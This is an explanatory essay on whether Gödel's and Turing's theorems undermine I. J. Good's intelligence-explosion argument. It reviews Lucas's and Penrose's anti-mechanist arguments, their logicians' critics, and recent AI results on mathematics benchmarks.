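# Does the idea of a self-improving superintelligence rest on a false view of computation?

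## The intelligence explosion and what computers cannot compute, 1936–1965

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Many who expect one think it will come about through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successor and the improved version then does the same. The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this process in 1965 and named its outcome an "intelligence explosion", which later writers often call the singularity.

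Some critics hold that mathematicians had ruled this out three decades before Good wrote. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing proved that certain tasks lie beyond any formal system or any program, and a self-improving machine would still be a program. A popular version of the argument, from the French science site Futura, starts from Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will finish or run forever. It concludes that the proof covers any artificial intelligence, since all are computing systems, and that this refutes the singularity. RBC-Ukraine, a news agency, relayed the argument in September 2026, and InternetUA's *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026) ("The limit of superintelligence") reprinted the piece on 7 September. Six weeks earlier Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". The University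 of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) reported experts who disagreed with him because AI cannot yet learn on the run or make itself smarter. A later system could overturn that objection, whereas the argument from Turing's theorem, if it works, would apply to all future systems too.

### Good's argument

The idea is older than Good's famous paper. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, finds it in a 1959 paper by Good and in a 1951 text by Turing, who thought that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and for a little more money, one with that of the baby Newton. They would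 educate it, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it "odds on" that machine intelligence had no "ceiling", but allowed that if it had one, machines would merely be very useful for retrieving information. The volume's editor was less sure, and added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time, and that human scientists might keep an advantage on them because they draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language.

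The version that everyone quotes is in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes Good only a few lines, and with its unstated steps written out it looks like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. The design of machines is one of the intellectual activities in which that machine far surpasses people.
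3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, and therefore a better machine than itself.
4. The better machine is a better designer in its turn, and machines of this kind do what they are capable of.
5. So there will be a run of ever more intelligent machines, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 depends on a small unstated inference, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) spells out in *The Singularity*. If a machine designs better than people do, it can design something more intelligent than the most intelligent machine that people can design. Since people designed this machine, it can design something more intelligent than itself. Chalmers also restates the whole argument using three levels: AI, which is at least as intelligent as an average human; AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent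 human as that human is beyond a mouse.

None of these premises requires the machine to be able to solve every problem. Good and Chalmers both compare the machine with people throughout. Muehlhauser (2012), replying to a critic of Chalmers, likewise says that an explosion requires only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Chalmers mentions a stricter sense of "singularity", in which speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time, but he sets it aside because the laws of physics would presumably stop such a process somewhere. He thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near that stopping point. RBC-Ukraine, by contrast, takes the singularity to be the idea that self-teaching machines will arrive at an absolute solution of all problems, and attributes it to futurists such as Ray Kurzweil. Turing's theorem refutes that idea, which is different from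 Good's.

Good's argument has weak points that have nothing to do with computability. Each machine could be better than the last and the total improvement could still be small, just as the sequence 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ... rises at every step but never reaches 2. Thorstad (2024) raises a similar objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but doubts that growth would then stay fast enough for long enough, since in most fields good ideas get harder to find as research goes on. He calculates that at 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years. Either slow growth or the limits of computation could prevent an intelligence explosion without the other.

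### What a program is

A program is a finite list of instructions, each so exact that carrying it out takes no judgement. Turing made this notion precise in 1936 to answer a question that the German mathematician David Hilbert had posed in 1928. The Musée Informatique's *Alan Turing, le père de l'informatique qui a bouleversé le monde* gives the question as whether there is a mechanical method for telling if any given mathematical statement is provable. Producing such a method would be enough to show that the answer is yes. But Turing thought the answer was no, and he had to define what a method is before he could show that none exists.

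Turing defined computation in terms of an imaginary machine. It has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol; a head that reads one square at a time; and a finite number of internal states. For a given combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what to write on the square, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. The machine halts when it reaches a combination for which the table has no entry. For example, to add one to a number written as a row of strokes, a machine moves right until it finds a blank square, writes a stroke there and halts. Turing also showed that one particular machine, the universal machine, can read the table of any other machine from its tape and imitate that machine step by step. A modern computer does the same when it loads software, which is why one program can take the text of another as its input.

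The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the Princeton logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote, given a pencil and unlimited paper and patience. It has no proof, because "by rote" is an everyday notion, but the evidence for it is good. In the same years, Church and others proposed definitions that looked quite different, yet all of them turned out to cover exactly the same calculations, and nobody has found a rote procedure that falls outside them. A question is called computable if some program always finishes with the right answer.

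People often use the name "Church–Turing thesis" for a much stronger claim, that a program can simulate every physical process as closely as anyone likes. Turing analysed a clerk following instructions, and his analysis doesn't settle what a brain or a thunderstorm does. The difference matters because one of the main arguments that human-level AI is possible relies on the stronger claim. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will one day be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an AI. He supports the second step by saying that a computer can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. That is a claim about physics, so a critic can reject it while accepting both the Church–Turing thesis and everything Turing proved. He replies that the singularity argument doesn't require the machine to be a computer in the ordinary sense, so if brains rely on a physical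 process that no program can simulate, engineers might build devices that use the same process. This reply keeps artificial superintelligence possible in principle, but it no longer supports the claim that superintelligence could be software for the computers people now have.

Theorems about programs still apply to modern AI, although defenders sometimes argue that they don't because modern AI learns and nobody programs it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", and in 1962 he compared its training to that of a baby. But a neural network on a computer is a long list of numbers and instructions for combining them with an input to produce an output. The procedure that adjusts the numbers during training is also a program. Together they form a single program containing billions of numbers that no person chose, and a Turing machine could run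 it, though very slowly.

Adding chance does not help either. If a program that tosses fair coins gives the right answer more than half the time on every question of some kind, then a program without coins can work through the possible tosses and give whichever answer has a probability above one half. New data from the outside world could in principle let a network exceed the limits set by the theorems, but only if the world does something that no program can simulate, and the argument would then depend on the stronger claim again.

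### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. The halting problem is to tell which will happen from the text of a program and its input. Suppose a program H could do this for every program and input, always finishing and correctly outputting "halts" or "runs forever". Then we could write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and runs H to find out what that program does when its input is its own text. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. Now run D on its own text. If D halts, H must have output "runs forever", and if D runs forever, H must have output "halts". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

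Turing's 1936 paper proves a close relative of this result, and the name "halting problem" came later. Logicians call a class of yes-or-no questions undecidable when no single program can answer all of them correctly. The proof shows how to construct, for any proposed tester, a program on which that tester fails. A better tester may handle that program correctly, but it will fail on a different one. The proof also assumes that the tester must always answer yes or no. A tester that may answer "don't know" can be right every time it gives a verdict, and the theorem doesn't establish how often it would have to give up.

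It is easy to tell whether many particular programs halt. Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two whole numbers, for example, is to divide the larger by the smaller, keep the smaller number and the remainder, and repeat until the remainder is 0. Starting from 48 and 18, it gives 18 and 12, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. The method halts on every pair of positive whole numbers, because each remainder is smaller than the one before, and whole numbers cannot keep shrinking without reaching 0. It is much harder to tell whether a slightly longer program halts, one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The conjecture dates from 1742, and mathematicians failed to settle it for well over two centuries.

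Undecidability is therefore a worst-case limit. It rules out a method that succeeds on all cases, but does not determine how many cases a method can solve. Strictly speaking, it also applies only to machines with endless tape. A real computer has finite memory and so finitely many possible conditions, and if it returns to an earlier one without new input, it will loop forever. An observer could in principle settle every case by waiting for the machine to halt or repeat a condition, but this is useless in practice because a memory of just 300 bits has about 10⁹⁰ possible conditions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

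### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

Besides whether a new program stops, a builder of self-improving machines would want to know whether it gives correct answers, is safe, and is better than the old one. In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that questions like these are also undecidable. His theorem covers properties of what a program computes, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, rather than properties of its text or running time. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has the property.

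The proof relies on the halting problem. For example, suppose a tester could tell, for any program, whether it prints 0 on every input. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its input, runs P on x, and then prints 0. The new program prints 0 on every input if P halts on x, and prints nothing if P does not. The tester would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

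RBC-Ukraine concludes from Rice's theorem that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safe behaviour under all possible conditions. This is right for a checker that must work on every program. But people can still prove that one particular program is safe, much as a single sentence was enough for the proof about Euclid's method, or build only programs whose structure makes such a proof easy. The theorem also doesn't cover questions with a time limit. Whether a program finishes within a million steps on a given input is decidable, because we can run it for a million steps and see.

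Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931, five years before Turing's paper. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference precise enough that a program can check whether a text is a valid proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In modern form, the theorem says that any consistent formal system that includes elementary arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor refuted. Gödel showed how to construct one. A Gödel sentence is a statement, built for a given formal system, that the system cannot prove if it is consistent. It is in effect equivalent to the claim that it has no proof in that system.

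The result is closely related to Turing's. If a formal system proved only truths and could settle, for every program and input, whether the program halts, a program could solve the halting problem by listing the system's proofs until it reached the one that settles the case at hand. No program can solve the halting problem, so every formal system that proves only truths must leave some halting questions open.

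Gödel's theorem applies to one system at a time and identifies no truth that every system must miss. Adding a system's Gödel sentence to its axioms creates a new system that proves that sentence at once, though the new system has a Gödel sentence of its own that it cannot prove. *Infinities, impossibilities, and the man in the white linen suit* (Harper, 2026), a blog essay that connects the theorem with the money now going into AI, therefore goes too far when it describes the theorem as showing that mathematics contains truths it can never reach.

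### Two forms of the critique

Critics use these theorems in two different arguments against superintelligence, which popular versions tend to mix. The first is that self-improvement requires deciding something undecidable. Before a machine replaces itself with a new version, it must determine whether the new version is better. "Better" is a property of what a program does, and by Rice's theorem no program can decide such properties for all programs. The critic concludes that no program can carry out the steps that Good's argument requires. This objection applies to steps 3 and 4, and would hold even for a machine that already matched the best human engineers.

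The conclusion follows from Rice's theorem only if a self-improving machine must be able to judge every possible successor. Judging a few and rejecting any it cannot assess might be enough. Human programmers work this way, and they have improved software for decades without a test that works on all programs. If human thought is computable, Rice's theorem applies to programmers exactly as it does to the machine, so an argument that the theorem rules out improvement by machines would also rule out improvement by people.

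The second form of the argument is that human intelligence is not computable, so no program can satisfy Good's first premise. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argue from Gödel's theorem that human mathematicians can do what no program can. The computer scientist Peter Denning, whose new book is the subject of SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, argues from tacit knowledge, which is what a skilled person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words. He argues that nobody can encode this knowledge for a machine. A forum post, *Programming AGI is impossible*, concludes directly from the halting problem that nobody can program human-level intelligence. That conclusion follows only if human-level intelligence includes the ability to solve the halting problem, and no human has shown any sign of having that ability.

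The second form is less well established than the theorems it borrows. William Rapaport, who wrote the "yes" side of a proposed debate book, *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that no proof that some part of cognition is not computable has won general acceptance, as the proof about halting did. He infers that there is no logical reason to think that AI won't eventually match human intelligence. That inference is fair, but the lack of an accepted proof against AI doesn't prove that AI will succeed. In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) argue that machines simulate human rule-following, but that the question of whether a machine can emulate human abilities is not well defined. If they are right, the optimists have as much trouble stating their claim as the critics do.

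Any supposed limit on computers raises two questions. The first is whether it applies to machines but not to people. If it applies to both, it gives people no lasting advantage, and a machine subject to it could still be far more capable than any human. The second is whether it takes effect at a level of ability that matters. Even a limit shared with people could defeat Good's argument if it stopped machines just above the human level, while one that applied only to machines would leave the argument intact if it concerned problems that nobody needs to solve. The halting problem, as critics usually present it, is a weak objection on both grounds, because no one knows of a person who can solve it and a superintelligence would not have to. Rice's theorem is harder to dismiss on the second ground, because a machine that rewrites itself does have to judge programs, and how far it can improve depends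 on how many worthwhile changes it can assess with the proofs or tests it actually has.

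## Whether mathematicians can do what no program can, since 1947

The theorems of Gödel and Turing could give people a lasting advantage over machines only if people can do something in mathematics that no program can. Lucas and Penrose claim that people can. Turing had considered the idea long before them, in a 1947 talk about the computer he was designing.

### Turing's plea for fair play

Turing's *Lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine* (1947) closes with an objection to intelligent machines. For certain logical systems, no machine can sort the provable formulas from the unprovable ones, so a machine built to do this must sometimes fail to answer. The objection holds that a mathematician would look for new methods of proof, and so ought to be able to settle any formula eventually.

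Turing replied that this comparison is unfair. Engineers could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also give wrong answers when they try out new techniques, but we overlook their mistakes and let them try again, while a machine would get no second chance. Turing concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems do not settle how much intelligence a machine may show if it is not expected to be infallible.

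A program can do more if it is allowed to make mistakes and correct them. For example, a program can receive the text of another program, first output "runs forever", then run the other program and change its output to "halts" if that program stops. Its last output is right in every case. Turing's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the program never indicates that "runs forever" is its final answer. Given a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and stops if it finds one, it would output "runs forever", and a correction might come in a thousand years or never. Mathematicians who believe the conjecture without a proof are in much the same position.

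In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, Turing argued that some mistakes are a by-product of intelligence. According to a well-known story, a teacher asked the young Carl Friedrich Gauss to add up 15 + 18 + 21 + ... + 54, and he wrote down 483 at once, presumably by using a formula for evenly spaced numbers. Turing imagined a class given five such sums and then a sixth, 23 + 34 + 45 + ..., in which the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might apply his formula without noticing the change and get the sum wrong, while the slower children, who add one number at a time, would get it right.

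Turing's best-known paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), contains a shorter answer. The theorems establish limits for any particular machine, but nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. He didn't want to dismiss the objection so quickly, though. For any machine, we can construct a question that it must answer wrongly or not at all, and we feel superior when it fails. He thought this feeling was genuine but not very important, since we often give wrong answers ourselves and have beaten only that one machine. Another machine may answer the question correctly. There might be people cleverer than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer than those people, and so on.

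A year later Turing went a little further and conceded that any machine will fail to answer some questions that a mathematician could answer. He described mathematicians' mistakes as an unavoidable consequence of their power to hit on an entirely new method. Rapaport, who quotes the passage in *Will AI Succeed?*, finds it unclear which questions Turing meant. If he meant Gödel sentences, the mathematician answers them by reasoning from outside the system, and a second program could do that too.

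### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel thought more could be inferred about the mind from the theorems than Turing allowed, but he was careful about what he claimed to have proved. Sieg (2006), in *On mind & Turing’s machines*, analyses a 1951 lecture in which Gödel stated his conclusion as a disjunction. Either no finite rule can produce all the axioms evident to people, so that the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are "absolutely unsolvable Diophantine problems". A Diophantine problem is a question about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations. Gödel called such a problem absolutely unsolvable if no proof a human mind can conceive would settle it. Both halves could be true at once.

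The reasoning is short in the notation of Koellner's *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018). Let K be the set of arithmetical statements that an idealised human mind can prove. This mind has none of the defects of actual minds, so everything in K is true. Suppose that some formal system F proves exactly the statements in K. Then F proves only truths, so by Gödel's theorem there is at least one arithmetical truth that F cannot prove, and that truth is not in K either. So either no formal system proves exactly the statements in K, or some arithmetical truths lie outside K.

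In his own version, Gödel identified one of the missing truths. His second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent formal system that includes elementary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If a program could list everything people can prove, people could never prove the consistency of their own mathematics or solve the corresponding Diophantine problem. Sieg points out that this conclusion requires the rules of inference, as well as the axioms, to be mechanical.

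Gödel believed that the human mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, though he didn't think he could prove either. He also concluded that the workings of the mind can't be reduced to those of the brain. Sieg lists three further assumptions this conclusion needs, all of which he considers controversial: people can in principle solve every Diophantine problem, the brain is a machine with finitely many parts, and every such machine is a Turing machine. Sieg also notes that Gödel used "the human mind" to mean something more general than any one person's mind, which makes it odd to compare it with a single brain.

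Gödel suggested that mathematicians might work systematically but not mechanically by formulating stronger and stronger axioms about infinite sets, each of which only spells out what they already mean by a "set". But he admitted that nobody could yet describe this as a definite procedure. Until someone can, we cannot tell whether this method can do what no program can or whether some people are just good at guessing axioms.

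Logicians disagree about the disjunction too. Avron (2020) disputes that there is a consensus in its favour and names half a dozen critics, including Koellner. The disjunction is a theorem of EAT, a formal framework Koellner describes, which has axioms for truth, for provability in a system and for provability by an idealised mind. But he doubts whether the debate is framed in sensible terms, and likens joining it to entering Kafka's castle. Whoever is right, only the first half of the disjunction would give people an advantage over machines, because absolutely unsolvable problems would be unsolvable both for mathematicians and for any machine that only matched them.

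### Lucas's argument

Others thought that they could prove what Gödel only believed. The philosopher Ernest Nagel and the mathematician James Newman made a start in 1956. Nagel and Newman, in *Concluding Reflections*, allow that the brain may have built-in limits of its own, but hold that its rules of operation appear far more powerful than those of the machines that anyone had conceived. Lucas gave the argument its standard form in a talk in 1959 and published it in 1961. It goes as follows:

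1. Any machine is a concrete version of some formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, then by Gödel's theorem there is a sentence that it cannot prove.
3. We can see that this sentence is true.
4. So we can do something that this machine cannot, and it is not an adequate model of the mind.
5. The same goes for every other machine, so minds are not machines.

Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher, had already answered this in 1960, in reply to Nagel and Newman. His objection concerns step 3. Gödel's theorem shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove this conditional statement too. Once we code formulas and proofs as numbers, the proof of the theorem needs only elementary reasoning about whole numbers, which a system that contains enough arithmetic can carry out about itself. But the system cannot prove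 that it is consistent. If it could, it could combine the two results to prove its own Gödel sentence. To outdo the machine, Lucas therefore has to know that it is consistent, which Gödel's theorem does not tell him.

Almost everyone accepts that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, and so accepts their Gödel sentence. But a program that works from the stronger axioms of set theory can also prove that arithmetic is consistent. Lucas's argument has to apply to a program that matches everything mathematicians can do, and the consistency of such a program would be far from obvious. Mathematicians have been wrong about far simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a system of logic on axioms he took to be evident, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own Gödel sentence, which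 is then false. A mathematician who had claimed in 1901 to "see" that the Gödel sentence of Frege's system was true would therefore have been mistaken.

Lucas replied that anyone who seriously offers a program as a model of the mind must hold that it is consistent, and once they say so, he can assert its Gödel sentence. But the machine could use the same information by adding the original system's consistency as an axiom. Lucas can then repeat his move against the enlarged system, and so can a program that keeps adding consistency statements. Turing's point about one-off triumphs applies here too. Krajewski (1988), in *Did Gödel prove that we are not machines?*, goes further and maintains that Lucas's argument begs the question and even implies that Lucas is inconsistent.

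The same construction works on people. In a 1962 reply, the philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas contradicts himself if he asserts it. Everyone else can see that it is true and assert it consistently, but nobody takes this as evidence that their minds are of a higher order than his.

Even if Lucas could always recognise a consistent system, his argument would have a gap, which the philosopher Paul Benacerraf pointed out in 1967. Lucas needs to know a machine's program to produce its Gödel sentence, and he might himself be a machine without knowing which one. If someone gave him a huge listing and told him it was his own program, he might be unable to check this, or he might confirm it but be unable to establish that the program was consistent. Gödel's theorem allows Lucas to be a consistent machine, as long as he cannot prove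 both that a given listing describes everything he can prove and that the listing is consistent.

Koellner makes this kind of criticism exact by using the EAT framework, which he takes to contain every assumption that Lucas and his allies make. Results by the logicians William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that no argument in this framework establishes that the mind cannot be mechanised. Whether the mind can be mechanised therefore remains open even after one grants Lucas all his premises about proof and truth.

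### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in 1989 in *The Emperor's New Mind* and added a claim about physics. Peter Denning, who now argues from tacit knowledge, reviewed the book in *Is Thinking Computable?* (1990) and called it the most serious attack he had yet seen on the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. Penrose observes that mathematicians keep answering questions of kinds that no single method can handle in every case. He also doubts that a procedure could have found Gödel's and Turing's theorems, since these concern the limits of procedures. He suspects that the laws of physics at the quantum level may be determinate but not computable. If the brain depends on such processes, a computer simulation would leave out what makes thought possible.

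The mathematical part of this argument confuses solving every case of a problem with solving one case. No general method solves the halting problem, but a person who proves that Euclid's method halts has solved one case, which a program could solve too. Gödel's theorem follows from standard axioms, like nearly every theorem that mathematicians publish. A program that listed all the consequences of those axioms, shortest proofs first, would eventually reach it. That search would take far longer than the age of the universe, so it does not explain how Gödel found the proof, but it does show that his discovery was not uncomputable. The remaining question is how he found the proof so quickly, and engineers can try to make programs find proofs faster.

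Denning was sympathetic to Penrose's conclusion but doubted his idea that mathematicians perceive timeless truths directly. He argued instead that people can step outside any particular interpretation of the world and devise another, while an algorithm is a fixed interpretation, and any rules for changing interpretations would be another fixed interpretation. This is close to Lucas's argument and has the same gap. People have stepped outside many interpretations, but it doesn't follow that they can step outside every one a program could follow, including whichever one might describe how they themselves change interpretations.

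Penrose's second book on the subject, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), contains a new argument that tries to close the gap Benacerraf had found. It doesn't require a mathematician to inspect a program and certify it. She relies on confidence in her own reasoning instead:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything the mathematician can establish.
2. She knows that her own reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. So, given the supposition, she knows that F is sound.
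3. Let F′ be F with the supposition itself as an extra axiom. Given the supposition, F′ is sound too.
4. So, given the supposition, she can conclude that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. But F′ can prove whatever she can conclude from the supposition, and a sound system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures her reasoning.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, concedes that people are fundamentally sound rather than making the easy objection that mathematicians make mistakes. He says the natural position for a defender of AI is that some sound system F captures our powers but cannot demonstrate its own soundness. We would then be sound without being able to know it in the way step 2 requires.

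Chalmers traces the contradiction to step 2, and we can see why without mentioning machines. Let S be the sentence "the mathematician never accepts S". If she accepted S, it would be false. She knows that she accepts only truths, so she concludes that she never accepts S. But that conclusion is S, so she has now accepted it. A being whose mind ran on uncomputable physics would reach the same contradiction if it was certain of its own soundness. The contradiction in step 5 therefore gives us no more reason to deny that she is a machine than to deny that she knows she is sound.

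Later work by logicians supports this diagnosis. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, finds that the argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, and that its premises are inconsistent if so. The usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate the reasoning or add further presuppositions. Stern, in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation of the argument. He constructs a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy succeeds, but judges the resulting argument intuitively implausible. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, calls Penrose's the most sophisticated argument that the mind cannot be mechanised, and builds a system, DTK, with the self-applicable notions of truth and provability that the argument needs. Gödel had anticipated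 the paradoxes that Penrose's argument runs into. He told the logician Hao Wang that resolving the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves would give a clear proof that the mind is not a machine.

The logician Solomon Feferman reviewed the book in the same journal as Chalmers. His review, *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), identified technical errors in its handling of the incompleteness theorems. Feferman was not persuaded by the argument, although he had little sympathy for the idea that mathematicians work like machines. In practice they proceed by trial and error, analogy and insight, and their results may fit into a formal system even though the way they reach them looks nothing like a derivation in it. Penrose answered his critics in 1996. He accepted corrections of detail but denied that they damaged the main argument, and he stressed that it concerned only statements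 that a particular computation never ends. This restriction makes the claim of soundness more modest, but it doesn't remove the problem that the mathematician has to reason about what she herself can know.

Few logicians agree with Penrose. Raatikainen lists Putnam, George Boolos, Martin Davis, Feferman, Shapiro and himself among those who see flaws in the straightforward arguments from Gödel's theorem to the conclusion that minds are not machines.

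Rapaport holds that because computability is a mathematical notion, only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of cognition is not computable. Practical failures and appeals to biology don't count. This seems right, but a proof would also need a premise about what people can in fact do, which mathematics cannot supply. Turing's proof about halting concerns an exactly defined task, whereas Lucas and Penrose have to add that people can recognise consistency, or know that their own reasoning is sound, and their arguments fail at these added premises.

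Rapaport also discusses a challenge from the philosopher Aaron Sloman that doesn't rely on Gödel. Sloman's example is slicing one corner off a solid with flat faces, such as a cube, and working out how the numbers of corners, edges and faces change. On a cube, the cut replaces one corner with three and adds three edges and one face, so the cube goes from 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces to 10, 15 and 7. Most people find this by imagining the cut and seeing that it must be so. Sloman doubts that digital computers can replicate this ancient form of mathematical thought. Rapaport replies that they need not, because AI, in his sense, only has to reach the results of human insight, by any route. Results are also what matter for superintelligence, because Good's machine has to design better machines than people can and need not picture them as people do.

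### From the mind to superintelligence

In 2012 two authors turned the theory of computability directly against superintelligence. One was Selmer Bringsjord, who was to write the "no" side of Rapaport's debate book. He argued that machines within the Turing limit, which can compute only what a Turing machine can compute, cannot build a machine that goes beyond it. For software, the reason is simple. If program A writes program B, then a single program that runs A and afterwards runs whatever A has written can compute everything that B computes. No chain of programs writing programs can ever leave the class in which it started. (New hardware might escape, if physics contains uncomputable processes that it could exploit.)

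The computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann reached a similar conclusion using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks questions about whole numbers by how often "there is" and "for every" alternate in them. The halting problem is on the lowest undecidable level, since it is only the question of whether there is a step at which a program stops. The next level, Σ₂, includes questions such as whether there is a number beyond which every input makes a program run forever. Even a device that could answer every halting question could not answer all of these.

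Wiedermann models a mind as a system that interacts with its surroundings and changes over time in ways that need not follow any single program. This makes it more powerful than an ordinary Turing machine. He derives an infinite hierarchy of such systems, including some above the human level, and places human intelligence no higher than the class Σ₂. Some problems in that class grow in difficulty faster than any computable function. He concludes that exponential growth in computing power will not help to solve them or to reach superintelligence.

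Wiedermann's bound is an upper bound, so it doesn't establish that people can solve every problem in Σ₂. A pocket calculator also lies within Σ₂. If people could solve every problem in Σ₂, they could solve the halting problem, and there is no sign that they can. So the argument does not show that a machine must master Σ₂ before it can equal us.

Both authors also need the premise that a machine can surpass humans only if it belongs to a higher class of computability. Turing's story about Gauss is a good test of this premise. Every child in that classroom could have added up the numbers with enough time and paper, so computability theory gives no reason to rank Gauss above the others. Nobody would conclude that he was no better at mathematics. Similarly, suppose a program could do a year of a competent mathematician's work in an hour, and we ran a million copies of it. Together they could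 compute nothing that the original couldn't compute eventually, but they would get through more mathematics in a week than the profession does in a century. Classes of computability sort tasks by whether a method exists, with no limit on time. Most of the differences we care about between minds lie within a single class.

The premise would fail even if Lucas were right. Suppose that for every machine there is a sentence that people can see to be true and the machine cannot prove. The sentence would be enormously long and would concern the machine's own program. A machine that could not prove it, but was far better than people at physics, engineering, medicine and the rest of mathematics, would still far surpass the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. To cast doubt on superintelligence, a critic has to show that people use the uncomputable part of their insight all the time, in ordinary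 proofs and designs, so that machines without it will fall short there too. Penrose believes something like this, and his claim, unlike Lucas's conclusion, can be tested against experience.

### What programs have achieved in mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute, with definite answers that a program can check. Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025 with 50 problems. The best score then was about 5 per cent, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems across the whole collection, Epoch AI published a corrected edition, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, with 43 problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected tier in September. It then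 solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it is no longer hard enough to tell strong systems apart.

The two scores come from different sets, so part of the rise may be due to the corrections, but not a large part. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a perfect system would still have scored well over half by solving the rest. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark marks final answers, not proofs. A system can reach the right number through a flawed argument or by relying on an unproved pattern, much as Gauss might have done with his sixth sum. Also, every problem on the list has an answer that some mathematician already knew.

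Open problems are a harder test because nobody can have taught the system the solution. In the run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of the 68 problems in the FrontierMath Erdős set, or about 3 per cent, compared with near-perfect scores on problems with known answers. This low rate is evidence against the view that the Tier 4 result made mathematicians redundant. But if solving an open problem takes insight, even 2 solutions count against a strict reading of "insight cannot be mechanised".

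The largest and newest body of claimed results dates from 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model wrote them, the same one behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to The Next Web's report *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the manuscripts include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, and a proof, for one special class of objects, of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

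It is not yet clear how much of this is correct. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. If Lean accepts a proof, the remaining risk is mostly that the formal statement is different from, or less interesting than, what the authors intended. A human expert can usually check that much faster than a long proof. The other manuscripts have no such guarantee, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. The collection was one day old on 7 October, and referees often need months for a single difficult paper, so it is too early to count 722 new theorems.

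None of this refutes Lucas. He claims that each machine has some truth it cannot prove, and no number of theorems proved by a machine could count against that. Results with Lean proofs fit his view, because any theorem that Lean accepts is provable in a formal system. The evidence does count against the stronger idea that gives his argument its appeal, that mathematicians use a power no program has when they find difficult proofs. A Turing machine, given enough time, could do whatever GPT-6 Astra does when it solves a Tier 4 problem. It would be strange if mathematicians needed uncomputable insight for problems of this difficulty when a program can solve them without it.

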